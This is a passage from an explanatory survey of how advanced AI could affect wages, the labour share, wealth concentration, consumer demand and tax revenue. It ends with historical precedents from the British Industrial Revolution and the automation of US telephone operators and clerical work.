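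People may also keep some work. Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as energy, logistics and science, from work the economy could grow without, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and the courts. In his model, AI takes over all the essential work. Some of the rest stays with people, but only because so many compete for it that pay is too low to justify using compute for it.

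Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers left to set up a zone without AI, they could produce whatever they produced before. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, the economy as a whole would gain from their leaving. No such gain is possible in an efficient market, so their wages must be at least as high as what they could produce on their own.

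Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that workers are much less certain to benefit. The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, while workers today would be moving from partial to full automation. It also assumes that firms pay workers the value of what they add, which may not hold if the owners of AI companies acquire overwhelming political power. Restrepo accepts that workers in the zone would also need land and energy that the AGI economy would use. The guarantee covers only the total, so one profession can lose as much as another gains.

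How suddenly a profession's pay falls depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once it becomes worth the compute, and pay adjusts gradually. If software is the limit, firms adopt each breakthrough as soon as it works. Workers in the profession may then earn a large premium for the last task AI cannot do, until AI can do it and their pay drops suddenly.

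### Bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think that the tasks AI cannot do will slow everything down. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely good software would add only 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Doing it infinitely well would add less than a fifth to GDP at their preferred σ of 0.3, but 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

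The formula also shows how the gain is divided. With an infinite supply, cognitive work becomes free, so cognitive workers earn nothing and all income is split equally between hands-on workers and owners of capital. At σ = 0.3, hands-on workers' pay and capital income both rise by almost 80%, but total pay falls by about a tenth. At σ = 0.5, total pay rises by about an eighth. Bottlenecks keep up the pay of people who work in them, so office workers would benefit only by moving into hands-on jobs, and their arrival would push pay there back down.

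The long-run split of income between capital and workers depends on what happens to the last few tasks that people do. If 3% of tasks are never automated, capital's share eventually approaches zero, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them. If machines take over every task, capital's share rises to 100%. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays at about 36%.

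Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complements, yet in their model wages can collapse while people still do 18% of tasks. Their model assumes that machines never get better at a task they have taken over, so getting more output from them requires building more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so automated work becomes plentiful and human work becomes scarce. Wages depend on whether AI makes the tasks it already does cheaper faster than it spreads to new ones.

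The evidence for that 3-point lead is thin. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace by a factor of two, the lead across private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates are also still changing. The estimated lead was 5 points in February 2026, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

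### Can a falling labour share raise pay?

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so pay can rise while the labour share falls, as eventually happened in the task model's worked example. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is normal today.

Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. For a given amount of capital per hour of work, some labour share gives the highest wage. If the actual share is above that level, automation raises wages by lowering the share. Autor and Kausik estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and the eleven other rich countries they studied. In the United States, they estimate that wages rise 2.4% when the labour share falls by 1% of its value, and that the falling share produced about 16% of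 real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The effect is plausible in direction but implausibly large. When the US labour share falls by 1% of its value, about 0.6% of national income moves from workers to capital. For wages to rise 2.4% at the same time, output has to rise about 3.4% with no extra capital. Even if machines did the newly automated work at no cost, the saving would be only about 0.6% of national income.

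The problem lies in how the estimate uses the capital–labour ratio. In its simplest form, which is close to what Autor and Kausik find for the United States, the wage is

w = λ × A × k^(1−λ)

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. Take an economy with $200 of capital per hour, and let the labour share fall from 60% to 54% while A stays the same. The formula gives a wage increase of 24%. Now write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, and the formula gives a wage cut of 18%. A result that changes sign with the unit of measurement cannot show whether the labour share is too high. The missing information is how much human work a dollar of capital can replace, which the task model takes from the cost of the machines.

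Autor and Kausik's own warnings are more convincing. If the labour share falls because companies gain market power, wages should fall too. And even if average pay rises, wealth can become concentrated enough to threaten democratic government when workers own little capital.

Suppose AI causes a larger shift, cutting the labour share from 60% to 20% while output doubles from 100 to 200. Total pay falls by a third, from 60 to 40, while capital income rises from 40 to 160. At that labour share, output has to triple from its original level before pay returns to 60, and by then owners receive 240.

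### Who owns the machines

The shift's effect on a household depends on how much capital the household owns. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth hold 59% and the top thousandth hold 15% (Barr, 2026). In November, he used another Federal Reserve source, the Survey of Consumer Finances, and put the top tenth's share at nearly three-quarters and the bottom half's at about 2%, the Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported. The figures differ partly because the survey leaves out the value of traditional company and government pensions, which are spread more widely than stocks.

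The next table applies the July figures to the example. It assumes that capital income is distributed in proportion to wealth, and that the bottom half receive 20% of all wages, the middle 40% receive 50% and the top 10% receive 30%.

| Households | Share of wealth | Income before | Income if output doubles | Income if output triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | 3% | 13.2 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
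| Middle 40% | 38% | 45.2 | 80.8 | 121.2 |
| Top tenth | 59% | 41.6 | 106.4 | 159.6 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 200 | 300 |

When output doubles, the bottom half become slightly poorer and the top tenth receive more than two and a half times as much as before. With the November figures, the bottom half lose an eighth of their income. The table probably overstates the middle group's income, because their wealth is largely in houses, which don't pay out AI profits. It also leaves out taxes and benefits, which could change every row.

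*AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), by the International Monetary Fund economists Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, combines household data with a task model to simulate AI's effects on inequality. In the simulations, AI can reduce wage inequality by displacing high earners, which earlier automation did not do. But wealth inequality widens, because high earners own more capital and so benefit most from higher returns on it, and many do work that AI makes more valuable. It widens most when firms choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive staff saves the most money.

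The analysis so far takes the current distribution of wealth as given, but automation can also change how fast fortunes grow. The worked example of the task model assumed that new investment would bring the return on capital back to normal. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that the return may stay higher permanently, because people will not hold much more wealth unless it pays better. In the earlier example, a return that stays 4.5% above its old level is enough to cancel the 3% wage gain. Higher returns also compound, so a fortune that grows about fourfold in 30 years at 5% a year would grow more than sevenfold at 7%. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo conclude that automation explains part of the rise in US inequality, through returns on wealth as well as wages.

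*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, extends the argument to an economy where machines can do all work. Thomas Piketty had warned that wealth would concentrate without end. Trammell and Patel think this was probably wrong about the past, because when rich people invest more, capital becomes plentiful, its return falls and wages rise. Under full automation, that correction disappears. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it. One saves 80% of its income and the other 20%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 2% a year. After 50 years the family that saves more is about 17 times as rich, and the other has no wages to fall back on. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that wealth cannot move to avoid it.

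Critics mainly dispute the premise that machines will do all work. Some expect people to keep paying for certain things because a person does them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value largely for the human struggle and achievement. Jones and Tonetti's model supports the critics only if people keep some tasks forever. In that case the capital share falls to zero, and otherwise it rises to 100%.

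Spending on machines can also stay small while their use grows. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers are everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP, because computing has become so cheap. Farm machinery replaced most of the jobs in the economy without making labour worthless. In both cases people could move to other work, so these precedents are weak evidence about an economy where they can't.

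### How many companies own the AI

Cheap computing helped workers and customers because many firms sold it. In the insurance example, software did a $10 task for $1. If only one company sold that software, it could charge $9.90. The clerk would still lose the work, but customers would save almost nothing, so the productivity effect would be very small.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) explains why the AI industry might end up that way. A larger developer has more data, better models and more computing power, each of which improves its product. Barr, who relied on this paper in the July speech, added that AI helps to develop better AI, so a company that is ahead can use its AI to get further ahead. If a few companies win, their owners collect most of the return on investment, and firms with worse access to AI fall further behind in productivity.

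Barr gave this as one possible scenario, not a prediction. In the opposite scenario, AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" (November speech, quoted in Reuters, 2026), and small businesses get skills and information they could not afford before. AI could tutor, coach and write software for people who never had an expensive education, and the least skilled would gain the most. New kinds of jobs might add to the gains. Barr said in November that competition had so far kept access to AI broad and smaller models might be enough for many businesses.

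Barr also noted that competition would not reduce inequality by itself. The equalising scenario depends on cheap AI and on workers whose labour is worth more when they use it. If AI can do the whole job, competition still lowers the price of what it produces, so displaced workers gain as customers. But they must pay for these goods and services with wages from other work, income from capital or state support, and the bottom half of American households own very little capital.

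## Models of spending, prices and public budgets during the change

Most of the models so far assume there are buyers for everything the economy can produce, which may not hold in a fast transition. Laid-off professionals spend less, housing and care may cost more, and governments that rely on taxing pay collect less just as more people need help. Each of these could lower living standards for years, even if the economy can produce more than before.

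### The crash scenario

The popular version of the spending argument is a fictional investment memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026). It is set in June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. CitriniResearch called it a scenario, not a prediction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described it as highly speculative, but it still held Wall Street's attention.

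In the memo, firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so other firms lose sales and cut costs in the same way. A typical company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Because companies' AI budgets grow while their total costs shrink, the recession doesn't stop the AI boom.

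In the CitriniResearch memo's scenario, the layoffs hit people who spend a lot. CitriniResearch puts the top tenth of earners at more than half of US consumer spending. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, and then it reaches the $13 trillion mortgage market. Unlike the loans of 2008, which were bad from the first day, these mortgages went to borrowers who had excellent credit until they lost their jobs. Mortgage delinquencies in the scenario are still well below 2008 levels.

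In CitriniResearch's scenario, unemployment rises sharply only in 2027, so a rate near 4% in 2026 does not refute it. The bigger weakness is that the scenario uses no explicit economic model, as the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complained. Smith saw two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could cause a crash, including a financial crisis set off by failing businesses, but thought neither very likely.

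The memo leaves out what happens to the money that staff lose. At the typical company, staff lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million to the company's owners or customers. Total spending falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the staff did.

A shift of income from pay to profits would probably reduce consumer spending. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 40 cents. If AI moves 6% of national income from pay to profits, as in the task model's worked example, consumer spending falls by 3% of national income. Unless other spending rises by the same amount, firms will sell less than they could make and cut production. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where labour's share of national income drops by 15 percentage points, consumer spending would fall by 7.5% of national income.

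### What could fill the gap

Investment is the most obvious way to fill the 3% gap. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm that wrote the best-known reply to the memo, put AI investment at $650 billion a year, or 2% of US GDP. That would cover two-thirds of the gap if all of it were extra spending in the US, but many of the chips are imported, so it covers less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, considers this support fragile. He thinks high share prices have done more than AI investment to keep Americans spending, and that one bad year for AI companies could hurt both.

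Citadel Securities also argued that output cannot surge while demand collapses, because everything a country produces ends up as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", the memo's phrase for output that never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out a slump, because when goods don't sell, firms make fewer of them and output never rises.

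Central banks can cut interest rates so that people borrow and invest more. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that this would still work in a heavily automated economy, because people would always find something to invest in, even if it were only better vegetable seeds for the garden. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) are less optimistic in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, AI moves income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, and this can cause a slump. Rate cuts can turn the slump into a boom, but AI makes it harder for the central bank to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Weak demand also lowers the interest rate that the economy needs, possibly below zero, and central banks have little room to cut rates that far.

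Companies might also stop by themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, argues that a collapse in sales would make firms cut AI spending, because they invest when they expect a return. This is convincing for AI that helps a firm sell more, but less so for AI that replaces staff, because a firm with falling sales has even more reason to cut costs.

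### Why firms may not stop themselves

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how a firm that automates can reduce sales across its industry while bearing only part of the loss. Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task saves a firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. But all ten firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only $3.50.

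Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and a firm keeps automating until the next one would cost $66.50 to integrate. The ten firms would earn the most in total if each stopped at $35, so they automate nearly twice as much as is best for them as a group. They do this even if they foresee the result, because each firm earns more by automating, regardless of what the other nine do. The excess grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist bears the whole loss itself, so it stops at the most profitable point.

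The trap does most harm when AI is barely cheaper than people. If AI costs $80 a task and nothing to integrate, every firm automates all its tasks to save $20 on each, and they all end up $15 a task worse off. This is the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo, except that here the owners lose too.

The model is weaker evidence for a crash than its title suggests. AI does every task that displaced workers used to do, so the industry produces as much as before, and the price drops until all of it sells. Profits and displaced workers' incomes fall, but production does not, and people who keep their jobs can buy more. The result also depends on how owners use their profits. If they spent half of them on the industry's products, the trap would vanish when AI costs $30 a task, but not when it costs $80. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the trap to appear as falling profits during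 mass layoffs, but accept that displacement has not yet been large enough to test this.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, also find that firms automate too fast, in their case because displaced workers cannot borrow against the income they often recover later. Suppose automating an office costs a clerk $10,000 this year and earns the firm $10,500 next year. At an interest rate of 4%, the firm automates. The clerk has a mortgage due and would give up far more than $10,500 of next year's income to keep the $10,000, but no bank offers that loan.

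Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American wages by occupation since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, and the best policy extends this to 22 years. The policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to nearly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain as much as if their consumption had risen 0.8%, other workers lose about 0.2%, and society as a whole gains 0.2%.

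These are small numbers, so borrowing limits alone are unlikely to cause a crash. But AI on Amodei's timetable would move much faster and leave more people between jobs at once. Professionals have more savings than factory workers, but much of their wealth is in houses and pensions, which are hard to turn into cash quickly. When Beraja and Zorzi counted a narrower set of assets that people can spend quickly, more displaced workers hit their borrowing limits, and slowing automation helped more.

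### When cheaper services make up for a pay cut

Lower prices can protect jobs as well as household budgets. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI competes with people for vacancies and ends up doing about a third of the work. In the simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if lower prices hardly increase sales, and by almost nothing if they increase sales strongly.

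People who keep their jobs clearly gain from cheaper services. In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro gives the example of two married nurses in CitriniResearch's 2028 scenario. Both still have work, as do nearly nine in ten people in the labour force, and AI has made many of the things they buy cheaper.

Whether people whose pay falls can maintain their living standards depends on what they buy. A household might spend all of its $80,000 take-home income, with $40,000 going on housing, energy and care, $24,000 on food, transport and other goods, and $16,000 on services that AI could make cheaper, such as insurance, banking, tax advice and tutoring. This split is only an illustration, and the $16,000 is a generous estimate. If those services halved in price, the household would save $8,000, enough to offset a 10% fall in take-home pay.

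| Price of housing, energy and care | Cost of the old shopping list | After a 5% pay cut | After a 20% pay cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $72,000 | $4,000 to spare | $8,000 short |
| Up 5% | $74,000 | $2,000 to spare | $10,000 short |
| Up 15% | $78,000 | $2,000 short | $14,000 short |

Even free services would save this household only $16,000, so they could not make up for a pay cut of more than 20%. The product manager in the memo lost 75% of their pay. The table slightly overstates the losses, because the household could buy more of whatever became cheap. But a mortgage payment stays the same in dollars however far other prices fall, and services get cheaper only if AI suppliers compete.

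Housing, energy and care may well become more expensive. Housing needs land, which is in fixed supply. In Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck model, hands-on workers' pay rises, which benefits Barro's nurses but raises the price of care. Building data centres also uses materials and power that other buyers want. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, demand from AI has been pushing prices up for two years. Memory chips cost substantially more, and the increase is now reaching consumer electronics. Citadel Securities found that the prices of commodities linked to AI had risen 65% since January 2023. Some of this pressure should ease once building slows, but until then households have to pay the higher prices, possibly while many of them are losing income.

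### Governments that live off pay

Personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Taxes on goods and services bring in a little under a third, and taxes on company profits about an eighth. The US federal government relies even more on taxing pay. Income and payroll taxes supply over four-fifths of its revenue, though the share from pay is somewhat smaller because income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. In CitriniResearch's scenario, federal revenue runs 12% below forecast while more people need benefits.

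Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could ever raise by taxing pay:

maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling on revenue from taxing pay is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. US taxes total about 25% of GDP, so with a labour share of 20%, no tax on pay could fund today's government. Even if output doubles while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, the ceiling falls by about a fifth in absolute terms. Real governments would run short much earlier, because reaching the ceiling takes a tax rate of 77% when labour's share is 60% and 91% when it is 20%.

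Korinek and Lockwood would replace taxes on pay mainly with taxes on consumption. People pay these whether their money comes from wages or wealth, and the rate is the same whether they spend now or save for ten years first, so the tax does not discourage saving. Raising all of today's US revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%. They argue that any tax on AI, such as a charge on tokens (the small units of text that language models process), should apply only to household use, because taxing business use would discourage productive investment. Much later, if AI systems use resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at around 4% a year.

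The weak point of consumption taxes is that very rich people consume only a small part of their income. Korinek and Lockwood measure well-being by what people consume, so a fortune that its owner never spends does no harm in their model. Such a fortune could still buy political influence, which worries Amodei. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, which would reach it. Korinek and Lockwood do accept taxes on capital income as a supplement where evasion or other practical problems limit consumption taxes.

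### The sum and the politics

In the earlier example of a large shift, output doubled from 100 to 200 while total pay fell from 60 to 40. A transfer of 20, or 10% of the new output, brings workers' income back to 60. It takes an eighth of capital income and leaves owners with 140, three and a half times their income before the shift. Any growth in output is enough to restore workers' income and still leave owners better off.

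The cost depends on who receives the money. Suppose a third of workers lose all their pay and the others lose nothing. Replacing the pay of only the displaced workers costs 20, or 10% of output. Giving every worker a basic income equal to the displaced workers' old pay costs 60, or 30% of output. That is a larger share of GDP than Americans now pay in all taxes combined. Including retired people and children would cost more.

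None of this shows that a government would do it. Owners would resist, and companies can report profits in countries with low taxes. The profits may also be earned abroad. Suppose a country produces 100, and its firms replace workers paid 20 with AI rented from a foreign company for 10. Unless the displaced workers find other jobs, national income falls to 90. Firms and customers at home gain 10, so even taxing away the whole gain would replace only half of the lost pay. CitriniResearch's scenario applies this to India, which exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year. Foreign clients switch to AI, and the rupee falls 18% in four months.

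Consumption taxes avoid part of this problem because governments collect them where the customer lives. Tax systems have adapted to big economic changes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state of the late 19th century, the modern income tax and value-added tax as examples, and notes that such responses sometimes came late.

### Comparing the proposals

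Basic income is the simplest proposal. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they worked slightly more than a comparison group. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. Neither result suggests that people would stop working, but the payments were temporary and far below a professional salary, and jobs were available. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income raises living standards without slowing automation, since it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates.

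Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old and new pay, so it costs less and rewards taking a new job. The United States has offered this to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to imports. It covered half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years, but only for people whose new job paid less than $50,000, which would exclude many displaced professionals. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to do as much good as their automation tax, which would cost far more in total than the US scheme ever did. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, wage insurance also shrinks the trap, because displaced workers keep spending.

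The AI companies have mostly talked about taxing capital. According to Jackson and Kanik, OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on large capital gains, company profits or lasting returns from AI, and Amodei said in 2025 that the response would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". Such taxes could pay for transfers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that a tax on profits does not slow automation, because the level of automation that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax.

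Only a tax on each automated task closes the gap in their model, and in the industry where AI costs $30, the tax would be $31.50. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing robots or computing power too early would discourage useful investment. Which view is right depends largely on whether lower interest rates can replace the spending lost when workers are displaced. If they can, there is much less reason to tax automation. Beraja and Zorzi's case for a temporary tax would still hold, because lower rates do not help a laid-off clerk who cannot borrow.

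Public ownership would give everyone a claim on AI profits before they arrive. Korinek and Lockwood discuss state investment funds, shares for every citizen, and windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits. They regard such stakes as insurance, since nobody knows how large the profits will be. Unlike a tax on ordinary returns, a fund does not discourage investment. It can also buy shares in foreign companies, which would help a country that rents its AI from abroad. But share prices rise when investors expect large profits, so a government that waits until the profits are obvious will pay a price that already reflects them.

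## Past machines and the people they replaced, 1760–1940

In the task model's worked example, automation lowers the average wage at first and raises it once investment has caught up, but the example does not specify how long this takes. In Britain, the first country to industrialise, it took about two generations, and many of the workers whom machines replaced never earned as much again.

### Engels' pause

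In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him and measured it. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Growth rates for shorter periods show that the worst of it came after 1800:

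| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% by the middle of the 19th, and returned to its old level around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to more than 40%, partly because landowners' share fell, and the profit rate doubled.

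Allen's explanation resembles the worked example. New industries needed factories, and their workers needed houses and towns, so more productive labour was of little use until these were built. Working families on average saved nothing and owners saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment could speed up only as profits grew. By the 1840s it had caught up. When Allen simulated the same inventions without Britain's population boom, wages kept up with output almost from the start, because the country did not have to equip so many extra workers. Rich countries today have slow-growing populations and far more savings, which is a reason to expect a shorter pause in wage growth from a similar shock.

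Other historians put more weight on bad luck. Harvests failed, the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain) kept them high until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the timing of the pause without any of these events.

The size of the pause in wage growth depends on the price index. Allen used Charles Feinstein's series, which divides manual workers' earnings by the cost of living. Gregory Clark built another index that shows faster wage growth, combined it with a lower estimate of GDP growth, and concluded that workers had gained more than owners. Allen replied that wages pause in Clark's series too, and that his model fits it almost as well, with a smaller shift of income away from labour. Clark's GDP figures also rely on rents from new lettings, which rise faster than the average rent when prices are rising.

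Nicholas Crafts made a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. Using newer data, he found that labour's share of income had hardly changed. Wages grew about as fast as productivity when measured in the prices of what Britain produced, but the things workers bought became relatively more expensive. On this view, productivity grew too slowly to make workers much better off. The dispute matters more for inequality than for living standards, because both Allen and Crafts find that the typical family's purchasing power lagged behind output for decades. Some of that output may also have come from a longer working year, which Allen did not adjust for.

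Wages don't measure the harm from dirty water and crowded housing. Life expectancy at birth in England rose until the 1820s, then stayed at about 40 years until around 1870. In Manchester and Liverpool in the early 1840s it was below 30. Men born around 1850 seem to have been shorter than men born a generation earlier, although the evidence comes largely from army recruits, and a volunteer army attracts fewer tall, well-fed men when other jobs pay well. Most of this damage came from cities that grew quickly and cheaply, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

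### The handloom weavers

Mechanisation raised the earnings of Britain's handloom weavers before it impoverished them. In the 1780s, spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn, which increased demand for weavers, and their number rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimated that between 1793 and 1817 the shortage of weavers nearly doubled their earnings compared with the pattern of the 1770s.

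Handloom weavers' high earnings made it worth replacing them even with a slow machine. The first commercially successful power loom, William Horrocks's design of 1802, passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and staff it with women, who earned less, and another new machine prepared the yarn so that one person could mind two looms. Allen calculated that if weavers' pay had stayed at its old level relative to other workers', the power loom would have had to run twice as fast to compete, a speed inventors reached only around 1820. In Ulster, where a linen weaver cost about a shilling a day, manufacturers hardly used power looms until the famine of the 1840s had reduced the workforce and wages rose. Programmers' salaries give AI companies the same kind of incentive to replace them.

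According to The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers*, cotton handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 pence by 1820, and more than halved after adjusting for prices. The MIT Stone Center (2026), a research centre on work and technology, attributes the collapse to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820, but Allen's figures suggest there were too few power looms to explain all of it. Britain had only 2,400 in 1813, which at the speeds of the time could have done the work of perhaps 4,000 of the roughly 200,000 hand weavers. Power looms made about 5% of cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% by 1845. Much of the early fall in pay must have come from the end of the wartime boom and the huge number of people who had joined the trade.

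After handloom weavers' pay fell, the power loom kept it from recovering and, in the 1830s and 1840s, destroyed their jobs. In 1820 the number of weavers was at its peak, so the trade would have looked healthy to anyone judging it by employment. If AI displacement of office workers followed the same sequence, their pay would fall years before unemployment rose.

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He soon took this back, probably because of what was happening to textile workers, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in other industries. Workers also need bargaining power to get a share of the gains, and British workers had little. Parliament banned unions until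 1824, few workers could vote, and troops put down the Luddites, who smashed machines.

### Telephone operators

The weavers were artisans, and most of the jobs that replaced theirs were in factories. A closer precedent for AI in offices is the American telephone operator, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven such women born around 1900 did the job at some point. Most operators worked for AT&T, then the country's largest employer. The rotary dial let callers connect their own calls, and once the equipment was ready, a city could change over in minutes.

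AT&T's regional companies switched cities to dial phones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated the changeovers from company records and thousands of newspaper articles. They compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not, allowing for larger cities switching sooner. After a changeover, the number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%.

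To find out what happened to the women who lost these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Most of the women had changed their names on marrying, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, telephone operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from cities that had not. Among women who had been over 25, the changeover cut the chance of having any job by about 7 points. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that after a year 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many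 after unemployment and at lower pay.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women before them, and no less likely to be in school. The share of working young women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties tended to get the office jobs, which paid about as well as operator work, while teenagers more often waited tables.

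The finding that employment held up is somewhat uncertain. The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women in these cities, and the estimate for their overall employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The data therefore can't quite rule out the possibility that every lost job left one more young woman without work. They also can't rule out a 10% change in wages. Feigenbaum and Gross's evidence of where the new jobs were makes it more likely that employment held up.

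AT&T usually raised its prices after a changeover, so these jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half per phone each year. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about this kind of "so-so" automation, yet employers found uses for the workers it displaced. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed a secretary before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after a changeover, so the outcome depended heavily on whether employers were hiring.

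The slow pace of change across the country also mattered. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but only 32% of AT&T's phones had dials in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchange was automated in 1978. In a separate study of the company, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that call switching was connected to nearly everything else AT&T did, so the firm had to reorganise before it could automate, and even then the machines were profitable only in large markets. The national labour market had 60 years to adjust, although the operators in any one city had almost no time.

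### Typists, bookkeepers and clerks

Other office machines arrived while employment was growing. Between the 1870s and the 1920s, American firms bought typewriters, adding machines and punch-card tabulators. The number of clerical workers rose from under 900,000 in 1900 to about 5 million in 1940, or from 3% of the workforce to nearly 10%. About a fifth of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950.

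Typewriters made letters cheaper but still needed typists, and railways, insurers and mail-order firms wanted vastly more letters, invoices and accounts. In the task model, the productivity effect was larger than the displacement effect. Dial telephones, by contrast, automated the operator's main task of connecting calls.

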